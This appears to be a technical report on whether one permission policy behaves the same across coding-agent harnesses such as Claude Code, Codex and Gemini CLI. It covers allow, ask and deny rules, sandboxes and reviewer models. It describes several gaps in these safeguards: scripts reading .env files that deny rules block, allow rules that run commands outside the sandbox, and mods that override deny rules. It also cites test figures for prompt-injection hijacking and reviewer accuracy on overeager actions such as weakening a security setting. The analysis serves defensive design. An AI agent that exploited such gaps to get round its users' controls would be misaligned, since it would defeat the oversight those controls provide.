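# Whether one permission policy can mean the same thing across different agent harnesses

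## What a permission policy does in an agent harness

A coding agent is a language model that can act on a computer by reading and editing files, running commands and calling outside services. The model itself only produces text. A second program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions and controls which actions go ahead. Users specify what they permit in settings files, and each harness has its own file format and its own rules for interpreting it. Those settings, together with the maker's built-in defaults, form a permission policy. Many developers now use several harnesses, sometimes on the same machine, which raises the question of whether one policy can produce the same result in all of them.

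*Harness Engineering* (2026), by Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, compares the source code of eleven coding harnesses, using a circulated snapshot for Claude Code. It defines an agent as a model plus a harness and divides the harness into seven parts, including the loop that alternates between model and action, the tools, the memory, and a part for safety and permissions. The safety and permissions part varies widely. In Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, it only limits cost and the number of steps. In OpenAI's Codex, it consists of policy rules, a model that reviews requests for approval, and isolation by the operating system on three platforms. So an agent can work with almost no permission policy, and what a policy can express depends on what the harness's developers chose to build.

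Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, use "harness" in much the same way, for the layer that supplies a model with orchestration, constraints and feedback. The term also has an older, different meaning in AI research, where an evaluation harness is the software that runs a finished agent through a set of test tasks. For the products compared here, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates the first sense most plainly in its glossary of November 2026: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

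### The path of one tool call

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix some failing tests. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists what the model might do: run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Each step is a tool call, a request by the model to use one tool with particular inputs. The first call names Bash, Claude Code's tool for running shell commands, and gives it the command `npm test`. The harness receives this request as structured text before anything runs, and can then run the command, refuse it, or ask someone whether to allow it.

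As of November 2026, Anthropic documents the order of the checks that follow, starting with hooks. A hook is a program that the user supplies and the harness runs at a fixed moment, in this case just before a tool runs. A company might write one that refuses any command on an internal list. If no hook refuses `npm test`, the call goes to the next check.

The rules come next. Each rule pairs a pattern for tool calls with a decision, usually allow, ask or deny, though what these decisions require of a harness varies more than the words suggest. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then applies the permission mode, and finally checks the allow rules. The permission mode is a setting for the whole session that can, for instance, approve all file edits inside the working directory. Some calls, such as reading a file inside the working directory, need no rule because the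 harness approves them by default.

If no earlier step has decided whether the command can run, and the session is in the mode Anthropic labels Manual, the user sees a prompt. Anthropic's example for this command shows the text `npm test`, the description "Run the test suite", and three options: yes, yes without asking again for commands of this form, and no. The second option also saves an allow rule in the project's local settings, so it applies to later sessions too. A good part of a working policy may therefore consist of rules that users saved just to avoid more prompts.

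A permission prompt doesn't always reach a person. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, in which a separate model reviews most actions and blocks the ones it judges risky. Codex had a comparable option in June 2026. An application built on Claude Code's software kit can answer the prompt in its own code. In headless mode, the harness runs from a script with nobody present, so there may be no one to ask.

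If the user approves, the harness starts the command as a process, and the rules then have little control over what it does. A test suite can open files, start other programs and contact servers, but the harness checked only the text `npm test`. The central warning of *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides from the University of Texas at Austin, is that tool-level rules govern tool calls but not the resulting processes. The remaining check is the sandbox, a set of limits on file and network access that the operating system enforces on a running process and everything that process starts. If a test tries to write outside the permitted directories, the operating system blocks it, regardless of the command's text.

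According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox was off by default in October 2026 and, when turned on, covered only shell commands. The tools that read and edit files directly ran outside the sandbox and followed the permission rules instead.

Finally, the harness sends the result back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. It can send back a refusal in the same way. When a user denies a call and adds a comment, Claude Code passes the comment to the model as the reason and the work continues. Blocking a call therefore does not necessarily end the attempt to do the task.

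Some tools come from outside the harness, through MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI tools to systems such as databases, chat services and bug trackers. The model requests these tools as it requests any other, and Claude Code applies its hooks, rules and prompts to the requests. But Claude Code runs local MCP servers outside its sandbox with the user's full access, so the sandbox does little to restrict these tools, and protection depends almost entirely on the checks made before the call.

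OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in June 2026, describes two layers of control in Codex. The sandbox mode determines what a command can technically do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. In a version-controlled folder, the recommended setting lets Codex read files, make edits and run commands in the workspace without asking. Codex asks before editing files outside the workspace or running a command that needs the network. Network access is off unless the user turns it on. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes these file and network limits as ones the user controls on macOS, Linux and Windows.

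When no rule covers `npm test`, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before running it, then runs it without further limits unless the sandbox is on. Codex on its recommended setting runs it immediately in a sandbox and asks only if the tests need something the sandbox doesn't allow. Both arrangements are defensible. But a user who wants "the same policy" in both has to say whether that means the same number of questions or the same limits on damage, because with these defaults Claude Code asks more and Codex restricts more.

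### The harnesses compared

Eight systems come up repeatedly in the rest of this report. All of them pair a model with tools, but some run in a terminal and others in a code editor.

- Claude Code, from Anthropic, runs in the terminal, in editor extensions, in a desktop app and on the web.
- Codex, from OpenAI, comes as a terminal program, an editor extension, an app and a cloud service.
- Gemini CLI is Google's terminal agent, at version 0.64.0 since 13 October 2026.
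- OpenCode is an open-source agent that works with models from many companies; in July 2026 Barbaste and colleagues described it as the most-starred dedicated coding agent.
- Cursor is a code editor built around an agent, with a separate command-line version.
- VS Code with Copilot is Microsoft's code editor combined with the agent from GitHub.
- Docker Agent, from the container company Docker, runs agents that a user describes in a configuration file.
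- Zed is a code editor with an agent panel of its own.

In May 2026, Google announced that individual Gemini CLI users would move to a new program, Antigravity CLI. On 18 June, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, Gemini CLI stopped serving the free individual tier and the AI Pro and AI Ultra subscriptions, but organisations with Standard or Enterprise licences kept their access. Paid API keys also continue to work, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026).

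Google has replaced Gemini CLI only for consumers and still releases new versions. However, Google's *Latest stable release* (2026) carries a notice that Gemini CLI is not optimised for the Gemini 4 Argon model and directs users who want that model to Antigravity. Judging by the two notices together, Google seems to be maintaining Gemini CLI for existing business customers. Antigravity is a different harness with its own controls. *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* (Copes, 2026) covers its permissions, sandbox, hooks and MCP connections. Consumers who had tuned a policy for Gemini CLI had about a month to work out what each part of it would mean in Antigravity.

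### Why anyone wants a single policy

In *Eight Coding LLM Tools, One Configuration* (March 2026), developer Dave Beckett reported using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, Copilot, OpenCode and two other tools across a dozen machines. Beckett began working on a shared configuration in mid-2025, after correcting a guideline in one tool and forgetting to update the rest for the third time. The guidelines are kept in a single file, and an install script copies them into each tool's format, so rerunning the script after an edit updates every tool.

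Copying the same text into each harness works well for guidelines, because they are instructions to a language model. Any of the models can read "No emojis in commit messages", wherever the file sits. Permission rules work differently. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, the harness enforces these rules, not the model. An instruction in a project's guidance file can change what the model tries to do, but not what Claude Code allows. A program has to parse each permission rule, and each harness has its own parser, so copying the text is not enough.

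Permissions gave Beckett trouble even within a single tool. Claude Code added rules to its settings file as Beckett approved actions, so a script that overwrote the file would have deleted them. Beckett instead merged the template's lists of allow, ask and deny rules with the lists already on the machine. This merge handles only Claude Code's file. Beckett counts permissions among the things that must stay in step "across tools that don't share any common format", and warns that a shared source gets harder to maintain if the tools come to differ in what they support as well as in format.

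This is one enthusiast's experience, and few people run eight agents, but two are enough to cause the problem. The opening homework in the Texas course asks every student to write a permissions block for Claude Code and a separate policy for Codex, in different file formats and with different settings. An organisation whose staff choose their own tools has to do the same work with higher stakes, because a ban that holds in one harness but not in another gives little protection.

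Some software also makes the choice of harness almost incidental. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands, an open-source harness, can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as interchangeable back ends, and that Omnigent, a program from Databricks, coordinates eleven vendors' harnesses behind one interface. Someone who gives a job to such a system may not much care which harness performs it, but presumably wants every harness to leave the password file alone.

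Beckett saw no standard emerging in March. By July, Barbaste and colleagues reported some movement toward one. Codex had adopted Claude Code's hook event names word for word and shipped an importer for Claude Code's settings. Shared names and importers make a policy easier to move between harnesses (translation programs make it easier still), but they don't establish that the policy does the same thing in each harness.

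### A five-line example

Take a small team that agrees on the following; call it the example policy.

1. Read the project but not `.env` files.
2. Run `git` commands without a prompt.
3. Ask before `git push`.
4. Refuse `curl`.
5. Allow the search tool of an MCP server named `issue_tracker` and refuse its other tools.

Developers commonly keep passwords and access keys in `.env` files. Git records a project's history, and most of its commands affect only the local copy, but `git push` sends changes to a server shared with colleagues. The `curl` program sends and receives data over a network. Searching a bug tracker is fairly harmless, but the tracker's other tools might close or rewrite someone's report.

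A new colleague would follow these lines without explanation. They would treat the third as an exception to the second, although every `git push` is also a `git` command. They would guess that the fourth is about data leaving the machine and wouldn't use another program to do the same job. They would understand that the rule against reading a `.env` file also covers printing its contents in the terminal. A harness has only patterns, decisions and a procedure for applying them, so each of these readings holds only if the harness's maker built something that produces it.

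The example policy also doesn't cover most of what an agent does. It has no line for editing a file or running `npm test`, so the harness handles those calls by its own defaults. Under the same five lines, the test suite may wait for a person to approve it in Claude Code's Manual mode, go to a reviewing model in auto mode, or start immediately inside Codex's sandbox.

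## When two policies count as meaning the same

The first line of the example policy lets an agent read the project but not its `.env` files. Someone who moves that line to another harness and says it still "means the same" could be claiming any of four things: that the text is unchanged, that every tool call gets the same decision, that the same things can happen on the machine, or that the author still gets what they wanted. People often treat these claims as one, but each can be true while the next is false.

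Suppose the team writes the line as two rules, first "allow reading anything in the project" and then "deny reading `.env`", and both harnesses accept that text unchanged. One harness gives deny rules priority over allow rules. The other applies the first rule that matches, which here is the allow. The same text therefore leads the first harness to deny the model's request to read `.env` and the second to allow it.

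If the team puts the deny rule first, both harnesses refuse. But the model can also ask to run a script that opens `.env`. In an exercise in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the reader puts a fake secret in `.env`, adds a deny rule for reading it, and leaves the sandbox off. Claude Code refuses the model's file-reading tool and also refuses `cat .env`, because it recognises `cat` as a command that reads files, but a script can still open the file. With the sandbox on, the same script fails, because Claude Code adds the paths in its read-deny rules to the sandbox's list and the operating system enforces them on every sandboxed process. Two harnesses that differ only in whether they pass these rules to a sandbox could give the same decision on every tool call, including the one that starts the script, and still differ in whether the script can read `.env`.

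Suppose both harnesses have such a sandbox turned on, so no script can open `.env` in either. The policy's author presumably wanted to keep passwords away from the model. If an old log file in the project contains one of those passwords, both harnesses let the model read the log. The policy then has exactly the same effects in both harnesses, but it doesn't do what its author intended in either.

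### Decisions as a function

Research on access control is much older than coding agents, and most of its formal work concerns decisions. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, treat a policy as a function that takes a request and returns a decision. Write *p*(*r*) for the decision that policy *p* gives on request *r*. In a harness, a request is a tool call with its inputs, and the three usual decisions have an order, from least to most permissive:

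deny < ask < allow

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi's order has two levels, granting and not granting. A harness needs a third level for "ask", which can reasonably go between them as long as someone is there to answer.

Two policies *p* and *q* are decision-equivalent if *p*(*r*) = *q*(*r*) for every request *r*. A translation of *p* into *q* is conservative if *q*(*r*) ≤ *p*(*r*) for every *r*. It may turn an allow into an ask or a deny, but it never makes a decision more permissive. A version of the example policy that denies `git push` instead of asking is a conservative translation, but one that allows `git push` without asking is not, however strict it is about everything else.

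A policy that refuses every call is a conservative translation of any policy, so a translation must also be judged by how much permitted work it blocks. *Brain API* (2026), which describes a control layer for AI agents, reports both measures for one translation. It translates policies from Cedar, an authorisation language that came out of Amazon, into the layer's own rule format and compares the resulting decisions with those of Cedar's own program on 81 requests. The two agreed on 78. The translation allowed nothing that Cedar refused, so it was conservative on this test, but it refused 3 of the 10 requests that Cedar allowed. The overall agreement somewhat overstates the translation's accuracy, because Cedar refused 71 of the requests and a program that refused everything would have agreed on all 71.

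The same test shows how much a policy's meaning can depend on a default that its rules don't state. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits. The developers had assumed the opposite default, under which every Cedar policy would have allowed any request it did not explicitly forbid.

Even with a written text and a clear question, the function may not be obvious. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi give a three-line university policy: faculty may assign grades, students may not assign grades, and anyone who isn't faculty may enrol in courses. A student asks to enrol, without stating whether the student is also faculty. On one reading, unstated facts are false, so the student isn't faculty and may enrol. On a second, unstated facts are unknown, so no line applies and a default decides. On a third, all the lines are read together. The first two would contradict each other for anyone who was both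 student and faculty, so this student can't be faculty and may enrol.

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi derive properties of whole languages from cases like this. They call a language "safe" if an incomplete request never gets access that the complete request would not. They prove that a simplified version of XACML, a standard policy language, isn't safe. Their counterexample is a policy that lets everyone except doctors read a log, so a doctor whose request omits the role can read it. Deny rules in a harness have the same weakness. A rule against reading `.env` applies only if the harness detects that a call involves `.env`, so a harness that extracts less information from calls will refuse fewer of them.

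Another of their properties, independent composition, holds when a whole policy's decision depends only on the request and on each part's decision about it. Translating a policy one rule at a time relies on something close to this property. The simplified XACML has it, and Lithium, a language based on first-order logic, lacks it. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi prove these results about languages, and they acknowledge that their model doesn't cover policies with effects beyond granting or refusing access, such as running a command but confining it in a sandbox.

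### Which calls correspond

Comparing *p*(*r*) with *q*(*r*) requires the same request *r* to exist in both harnesses, and often it doesn't. For example, Claude Code has a dedicated tool for reading files, so its call "read `.env`" has no exact counterpart in a harness that reads files only through the shell. The comparison then needs a matching *m* that pairs each call *r* in one harness with a call *m*(*r*) in the other, and the test for equivalence becomes *p*(*r*) = *q*(*m*(*r*)). Pairing the read with `cat .env` seems natural, but other commands also display a file, and including them in the matching makes the test harder to pass.

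The fourth line of the example policy, which refuses `curl`, is harder to compare. Suppose the second harness has a built-in tool for fetching web pages and the first has none. Calls to that tool have no counterpart in the first harness, so the two policies can agree on every matched call while the second agent fetches pages freely. Whether the tool should count as a counterpart of `curl` depends on why the team banned `curl`. Matching calls therefore depends on the team's intention, even though intention is not part of the definition of decision equivalence.

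Published methods mostly avoid the difficulty by fixing the requests in advance. Cedar has a schema, a file that declares which kinds of users, resources and actions exist. *AutoCedar* (2026), which uses AI agents to write Cedar policies, always compares policies over the requests that one schema defines. Two harnesses with different tools have no common set of requests until someone defines one. In *On Security Policy Migrations* (2020), Lobo, Bertino and Russo studied the more general problem of moving a policy from one device to another, and concluded that the policy's meaning has to be reinterpreted for the target device and the setting where it is deployed.

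Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, put a matching of this kind directly into their definition, and they apply it to effects. Let *P* be the policy that the user approved and *M*(*P*) the credentials and rules that implement it. Let *E* give the effects that those controls allow, and let α describe each effect in the policy's own vocabulary. An implementation preserves the policy's restrictions if

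α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

where ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. This is conservative translation for effects: the implementation may block permitted operations but may not allow anything extra. Two implementations are effect-equivalent if they leave exactly the same effects possible, described in one shared vocabulary.

In their example, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The written policy records the content and the recipient correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail without limiting either. The mail service checks that credential without error and would deliver the summary to Bob. The user's restriction is lost even though every component followed its own rule.

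Zhou and Zhang also describe when a program could check their condition. The policy and the descriptions of what each tool does must use a simple enough logic, α must never omit a resource that a call might touch, and confinement must stop processes from acting outside the checks. These requirements are hard to meet for a coding agent. For example, an accurate description of what a test suite might do is very broad unless a sandbox limits what the suite can do.

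### What a program can prove about two policies

When two policies are written in the same language and apply to the same requests, software can compare them exhaustively. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a tool that compares two versions of an XACML policy. Margrave converts each version into a diagram that leads from the facts of a request to a decision, then combines the diagrams. The combined diagram shows every combination of facts for which the decision changed, and how it changed, for instance from deny to permit.

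Their running example is again a university, where an administrator adds teaching assistants to the policy and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight kinds of request that are newly permitted, and four of them involve final grades, which assistants shouldn't touch. The administrator can spot the mistake in the list without having written a rule about final grades beforehand. On a real conference-management system's policy, with 50 variables, the comparison took two milliseconds.

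Margrave covers only part of XACML, leaving out complex conditions among other things. One of its operations also relies on a complete list of the values an attribute can take, which is possible for a university's roles and grade types but not for shell commands.

Cedar's designers made comparing policies a goal of the language. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler that turns two sets of policies into a logical formula, which has a solution only if the two sets decide some request differently. A solver then either proves that no such request exists or produces one. In the paper's example, a to-do list application has one rule that lets any user create lists and view their own, and another that forbids interns from creating lists. A developer merges the two into one rule with an exception for interns. The solver finds that Aaron, an intern, could view his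 own lists under the old policy but can't under the new one. The new policy is stricter, so it would pass as a conservative translation, but it is not equivalent. The team's test questions took an average of 75 milliseconds to encode and solve.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, described a command-line tool for such comparisons in June 2025. It classifies a new set of policies as equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, which means that each set allows something the other refuses. A translation between harnesses could easily be incomparable with the original, for example if it is stricter about files and looser about the network. Cedar can allow or deny a call but has no "ask" decision. For harnesses that have all three, the comparison has to cover both the set of calls that run without a prompt and the set that the harness doesn't refuse outright. A translation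 is conservative only if it adds no calls to either set.

A proof of this kind covers every request the schema allows, which testing cannot do. However, it applies to the policies, not to the program that enforces them. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) points out that Cedar's proofs use a mathematical model of the language, and that only randomised testing connects the model to the engine that makes the decisions. A comparison of two harnesses would start with less, because someone would first have to build a precise model of how each harness reads its rules.

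Sometimes the target format can't express an equivalent policy. *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies* (Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer, 2026) shows that a format in which the first matching rule wins can express any pattern of permit and deny decisions. A format in which deny always wins can't, unless its rules can also test that a condition is absent. Suppose a team allows `git` and denies `git push`, but allows `git push --dry-run`, which only reports what a push would do. In a deny-always-wins format without such tests, any rule that blocks the push also blocks the dry run. Deciding whether a given policy can be converted is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, although the same researchers had earlier found that standard solvers handled one such conversion in reasonable time. This report's example policy has only one layer of exceptions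 and avoids the problem.

### Intentions with no rule behind them

All of these methods begin with a rule that a program can enforce. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) asked how often developers' security rules have an enforceable counterpart. Yan examined CLAUDE.md files, which developers write to guide Claude Code's model and which the harness doesn't enforce.

Yan collected 481 public files through a GitHub search in August 2026, split them into lines and sentences, and kept as candidates the 4,661 that contained words such as "must", "never" or "ask before". A language model classified 870 candidates as security rules, and 144 of those (16.6%) as rules that a built-in Claude Code control could apply in full without extra code. Two security practitioners then independently labelled the same 180 candidates without seeing the model's labels. They agreed about the control for 111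 of the 115 candidates that both considered security rules. After they settled their disagreements, the weighted estimate of the share of security rules with such a control was 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). Under one practitioner's looser standard, which accepted a control that covered only part of a rule, it was 14.3%.

The large spread comes mostly from differences in what counts as a match. "Do not run rails credentials" counts because a deny rule can block that command. Claude Code's permission rules check commands and paths but can't inspect what a commit contains, so "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no match. An instruction to run `npm publish` only when cutting a release also has no match, because a rule can name the command but can't detect whether a release is under way. The third line of the example policy would count by this standard, since Yan treats "commit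 and push only when asked" as enforceable through an ask rule. But if the `curl` ban means that no data may leave the machine except to the model's provider, it resembles "only LLM API calls leave the network", a rule that failed the strict standard.

When an instruction without a matching control moves to another harness, decision equivalence does not apply, because neither harness has a rule that enforces the instruction.

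The 4.4% figure covers one product and a sample of mostly recent, little-known projects. Yan didn't count hooks as built-in controls, because they need code or a model's judgement. In a separate check of 50 complete files, the keyword search found only about two-thirds of the security rules. Developers who have already put a deny rule in the settings also have less need to repeat it in CLAUDE.md, so enforceable rules probably make up a larger share of everything developers want from an agent than of what they write in that file.

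## What allow, ask and deny each mean

Two harnesses can have rules that assign the same decision to the same command and still treat the command differently. The order deny < ask < allow ranks the decisions within one harness. It doesn't guarantee that "allow" grants the same access in every harness, that a person answers every "ask", or that a rule meant as "deny" blocks anything.

### Allow

Anthropic defines an allow rule in Claude Code as permission to use a tool without manual approval, so the command runs much as it would if a person had approved it. OpenCode's *Permissions* gives "allow" the same narrow meaning in version 2.

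In Codex's command rules, `allow` grants more than it does in Claude Code. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, an undated page about a feature that OpenAI labels experimental, `allow` makes Codex run the command outside the sandbox without a prompt. These rules decide which commands may leave the sandbox, and a command that works inside it usually needs no rule. So a developer who copies an allow rule for `npm test` from Claude Code to Codex gains little convenience, but the tests now run without the sandbox's limits on files and network.

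Cursor may be closer to Codex on this point. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, current to version 3.23 of October 2026, allowlisted calls run immediately, while other shell commands run in the sandbox when possible.

Allow rules also have exceptions, which differ between harnesses. In Claude Code, an allow rule can't approve a command that the harness recognises as deleting the user's home directory. According to Google's *Policy engine*, also undated, Gemini CLI still asks about a command that sends its output to a file or takes its input from one, unless the matching allow rule explicitly permits this redirection.

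In Claude Code's auto mode, a call that matches an allow rule usually skips the model's review, so Claude Code ignores the broadest allow rules in this mode, such as those for every shell command or for an interpreter like Python. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% have interpreter rules that are nearly equivalent in practice. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that "a sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users let every command beginning with `python` run outside the sandbox. In a harness that applies such rules as written, they let the agent do almost anything.

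### Ask

An ask rule postpones the decision, so its meaning depends on who decides. In Claude Code, an ask rule for `git push` prompts a person in both Manual and auto mode. A command that no rule covers goes to a person in Manual mode but to the reviewing model in auto mode. Claude Code thus has two kinds of "ask", the user's explicit rule and the harness's default.

Codex, by contrast, lets a user turn on a feature that sends approval requests to a separate Codex agent instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and the sandbox's limits stay the same. By that description, the agent can also answer the prompt that a user's own rule for `git push` produces. A team that wants a colleague to look at every push would therefore get that from an ask rule in Claude Code but not necessarily in Codex.

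Users of Cursor's Auto-review write in plain English what they want checked, for example "Every AWS CLI command should go through approval first." The reviewing model then leans toward blocking such commands. After a block, the agent may try another approach, and Cursor prompts the user only if the agent decides that the blocked action still makes sense. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a VS Code setting, "Assisted permissions", in which a model also reviews calls before the user does, but that model can only approve a call or pass it to the user.

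Docker Agent can turn an ask rule into any of the three outcomes. Docker's *Permissions*, an undated page, describes safety modes that apply to a whole session. If the user has chosen `balanced`, `restricted` or `autonomous`, the mode overrides an ask rule in an agent's configuration file. For example, if the file has an ask rule for `git push` and no allow rule matches the command, the push runs without a prompt in `autonomous` mode. In `restricted` mode, Docker Agent refuses the push unless the command counts as safe. Docker's reason is that the file's author may be a stranger, whose wishes shouldn't outrank the user's. An ask rule that the user sets for the session always prompts, but a team that keeps line 3 of the example policy in a shared configuration file can't rely on that line to prompt once a member picks `autonomous`.

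Even an explicit permission label can be misleading. For example, a developer using Anthropic's TypeScript kit for building agents can mark a custom tool `always_ask`, but in auto mode Claude Code can approve calls to that tool before the developer's own approval code runs.

Review by a model also doesn't fit well with the definition of a policy as a function *p*(*r*) of the tool call alone. In auto mode, Anthropic's reviewing model also considers the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", it blocks pushes that it would normally allow. It rereads that instruction from the transcript at each check, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. The decision is closer to *p*(*r*, *h*), where *h* is the conversation so far, and a model may not give the same answer twice for the same *r* and *h*. Two harnesses with different reviewing models can therefore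 be equivalent only statistically, over many calls.

The vendors' own tests give some idea of how accurate these reviewers are. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89% of these commands. The testers refused 13.6% overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because the environment was artificial and they had nothing of their own to lose. Still, users approve 97% of Claude Code's real prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but together with the experiment it suggests that "ask a person" is weaker protection than it sounds.

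Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox in a sample of OpenAI's internal sessions from March 2026. On synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, such as weakening a security setting, it correctly refused 90.3%. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox without review, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent took a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

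Anthropic also commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which in July 2026 ran 720 attempts to hijack each agent through hostile content. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex's Auto-review. That gap is weak evidence about the reviewers, because most of it came from the models running the agents. With no review, the success rate averaged 0.09% against Claude models and was 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer after the test.

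Harnesses also differ in how much a person's answer covers. If a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, the saved rule applies in that repository. Codex saves the equivalent approval in the user's personal rules, which it loads in every project, and the approval also lets the command run outside the sandbox. In Gemini CLI, approving a tool for all future sessions in the default mode covers that mode and the more permissive ones, but not the read-only planning mode. The effect of a refusal also varies. In OpenCode, rejecting one request rejects every other pending request in the session. In Claude Code, refusing a request in the main conversation without adding a comment ends the agent's turn.

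### When nobody can answer

In headless mode, each harness needs another rule for "ask". Gemini CLI treats it as deny. According to Google's *Headless mode reference*, Gemini CLI enters this mode when a user supplies a prompt with the `-p` flag or when it runs without an interactive terminal. Moving a job from a developer's terminal to a build server can therefore turn every ask into a deny, even if the policy stays the same. Gemini CLI lets users limit a rule to interactive or headless sessions, so a team can write separate rules for each.

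Claude Code behaves similarly from version 2.1.302. A run started with `-p` and no chosen mode begins in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless an allow rule, a hook or the surrounding program approves it. Before that version, some of these runs could start in auto mode, where the reviewing model decides whether to allow such calls. Users can still choose auto mode for a headless run. An interactive session in auto mode goes back to prompting the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. A headless run cannot prompt, so Claude Code keeps refusing the blocked actions and the agent continues with the rest of the task. A separate mode, `dontAsk`, denies every call that would otherwise prompt the user, including calls that match explicit ask rules.

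Users and scripts connect to OpenCode through a program called a client. Each non-interactive client can have its own way of handling requests for approval, and OpenCode guarantees only that configured deny rules hold. The same policy file can therefore give different results in two OpenCode clients. Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval, because each runs on its own machine.

Turning "ask" into "deny" is conservative in the sense defined earlier, but it can stop a job that depends on an approved push. Some users want "ask" to become "deny" even when they are present. In the Cursor forum thread *Disable permissions ask in sandbox*, Hedi_Ghediri asked for a way to make a blocked command fail so that the agent could react, and was told that Cursor's interactive terminal program had no such option.

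### Deny

A deny rule can block a call when the model makes it, or it can hide the tool from the model entirely. Claude Code does either, depending on how much the rule covers. It hides Bash if a rule denies the whole tool, but if a rule denies only `rm` commands, it leaves Bash available and blocks the matching calls. Gemini CLI similarly hides a tool if the deny rule has no condition on the tool's inputs. Google recommends hiding tools this way, saying it is more secure and saves space in the model's context.

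Hiding a tool from the model and refusing calls to it prevent the same calls, so the two methods look identical if we compare only decisions. The agent may still behave differently. After a refusal, the model may look for another way to get the same result, whereas if the tool is hidden, the model plans without it. Codex and Gemini CLI both let whoever writes a deny rule attach an explanation that can go back to the model. OpenAI recommends using it to name an alternative, for example "Use `rg` instead of `grep`." A translator that carries over only the decision drops this guidance.

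VS Code's terminal settings fit the terms allow, ask and deny least well. They map each command to `true` or `false`. Microsoft states that `false` requires approval but doesn't block the command, so it means ask even though it looks like deny. If the example team writes line 4 as `"curl": false`, a user can approve `curl` with one click, so translating a deny rule into this setting weakens the rule.

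A `false` terminal rule in VS Code does not always produce a prompt. In Copilot harness sessions, VS Code can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it reads the terminal rules, so a matching `false` rule has no effect on them. At the "Allow all" level, the agent's calls run without confirmation. The user needs a hook to refuse a command outright.

Claude Code's deny rules apply in every permission mode, including `bypassPermissions`, which skips almost all prompts, but Anthropic documents exceptions. A deny rule can't block the `EndConversation` tool while the model has any other tool. A mod, which is an add-on that users can install, can also approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block if the machine has neither an organisation's managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login.

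### When no rule matches

A harness's stated default can be misleading by itself. OpenCode asks when no rule matches, but each of its agents starts with a base policy whose first rule allows every action on every resource, so with the default settings some rule always matches. Edits, shell commands and even access to files outside the project go ahead without a prompt. The main exception in that policy is for `.env` files, which OpenCode asks before reading.

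Claude Code in Manual mode asks before file edits and most shell commands. It runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking, including `git` commands that only display information. Gemini CLI's default policies also allow tools that read and ask before using tools that write, but they classify the whole shell as a tool that writes.

Docker Agent sorts each unmatched call into safe, destructive or unknown, and the safety mode then decides:

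| Safety mode | Safe call | Destructive or unknown call |
|---|---|---|
| `strict` | ask | ask |
| `balanced` | allow | ask |
| `restricted` | allow | deny |
| `autonomous` | allow | allow |

By default, Docker Agent approves read-only tools and asks about everything else. Its four modes cover nearly the whole range of defaults in the other harnesses, from allowing nearly everything, as OpenCode does, to refusing, as a headless Claude Code run does. Because defaults differ this much, a translator has to choose one for the author if a policy doesn't state its own.

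### Line 2 of the example policy

Line 2 is "Run `git` commands without a prompt." The clearest test is `git commit`, which a harness can't treat as read-only because it records changes in the project's history. The table gives the result before and after the team adds line 2 as an allow rule for all `git` commands.

| Harness and setting | `git commit` without the rule | `git commit` with the rule |
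|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | asks the user | runs |
| Claude Code, auto mode | a model decides | runs, apparently without review |
| Codex, recommended setting | needs approval to leave the sandbox | runs outside the sandbox |
| Gemini CLI, default mode | asks the user | runs |
| OpenCode, base policy | runs | runs |
| Docker Agent, `balanced` | asks the user | runs |
| Docker Agent, `restricted` | refuses | runs |

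In the last column, the commit always runs without a prompt, but the rule has different effects across harnesses. In OpenCode it changes nothing, so a team that tested the policy there would see line 2 appear to work even if the rule contained a typo.

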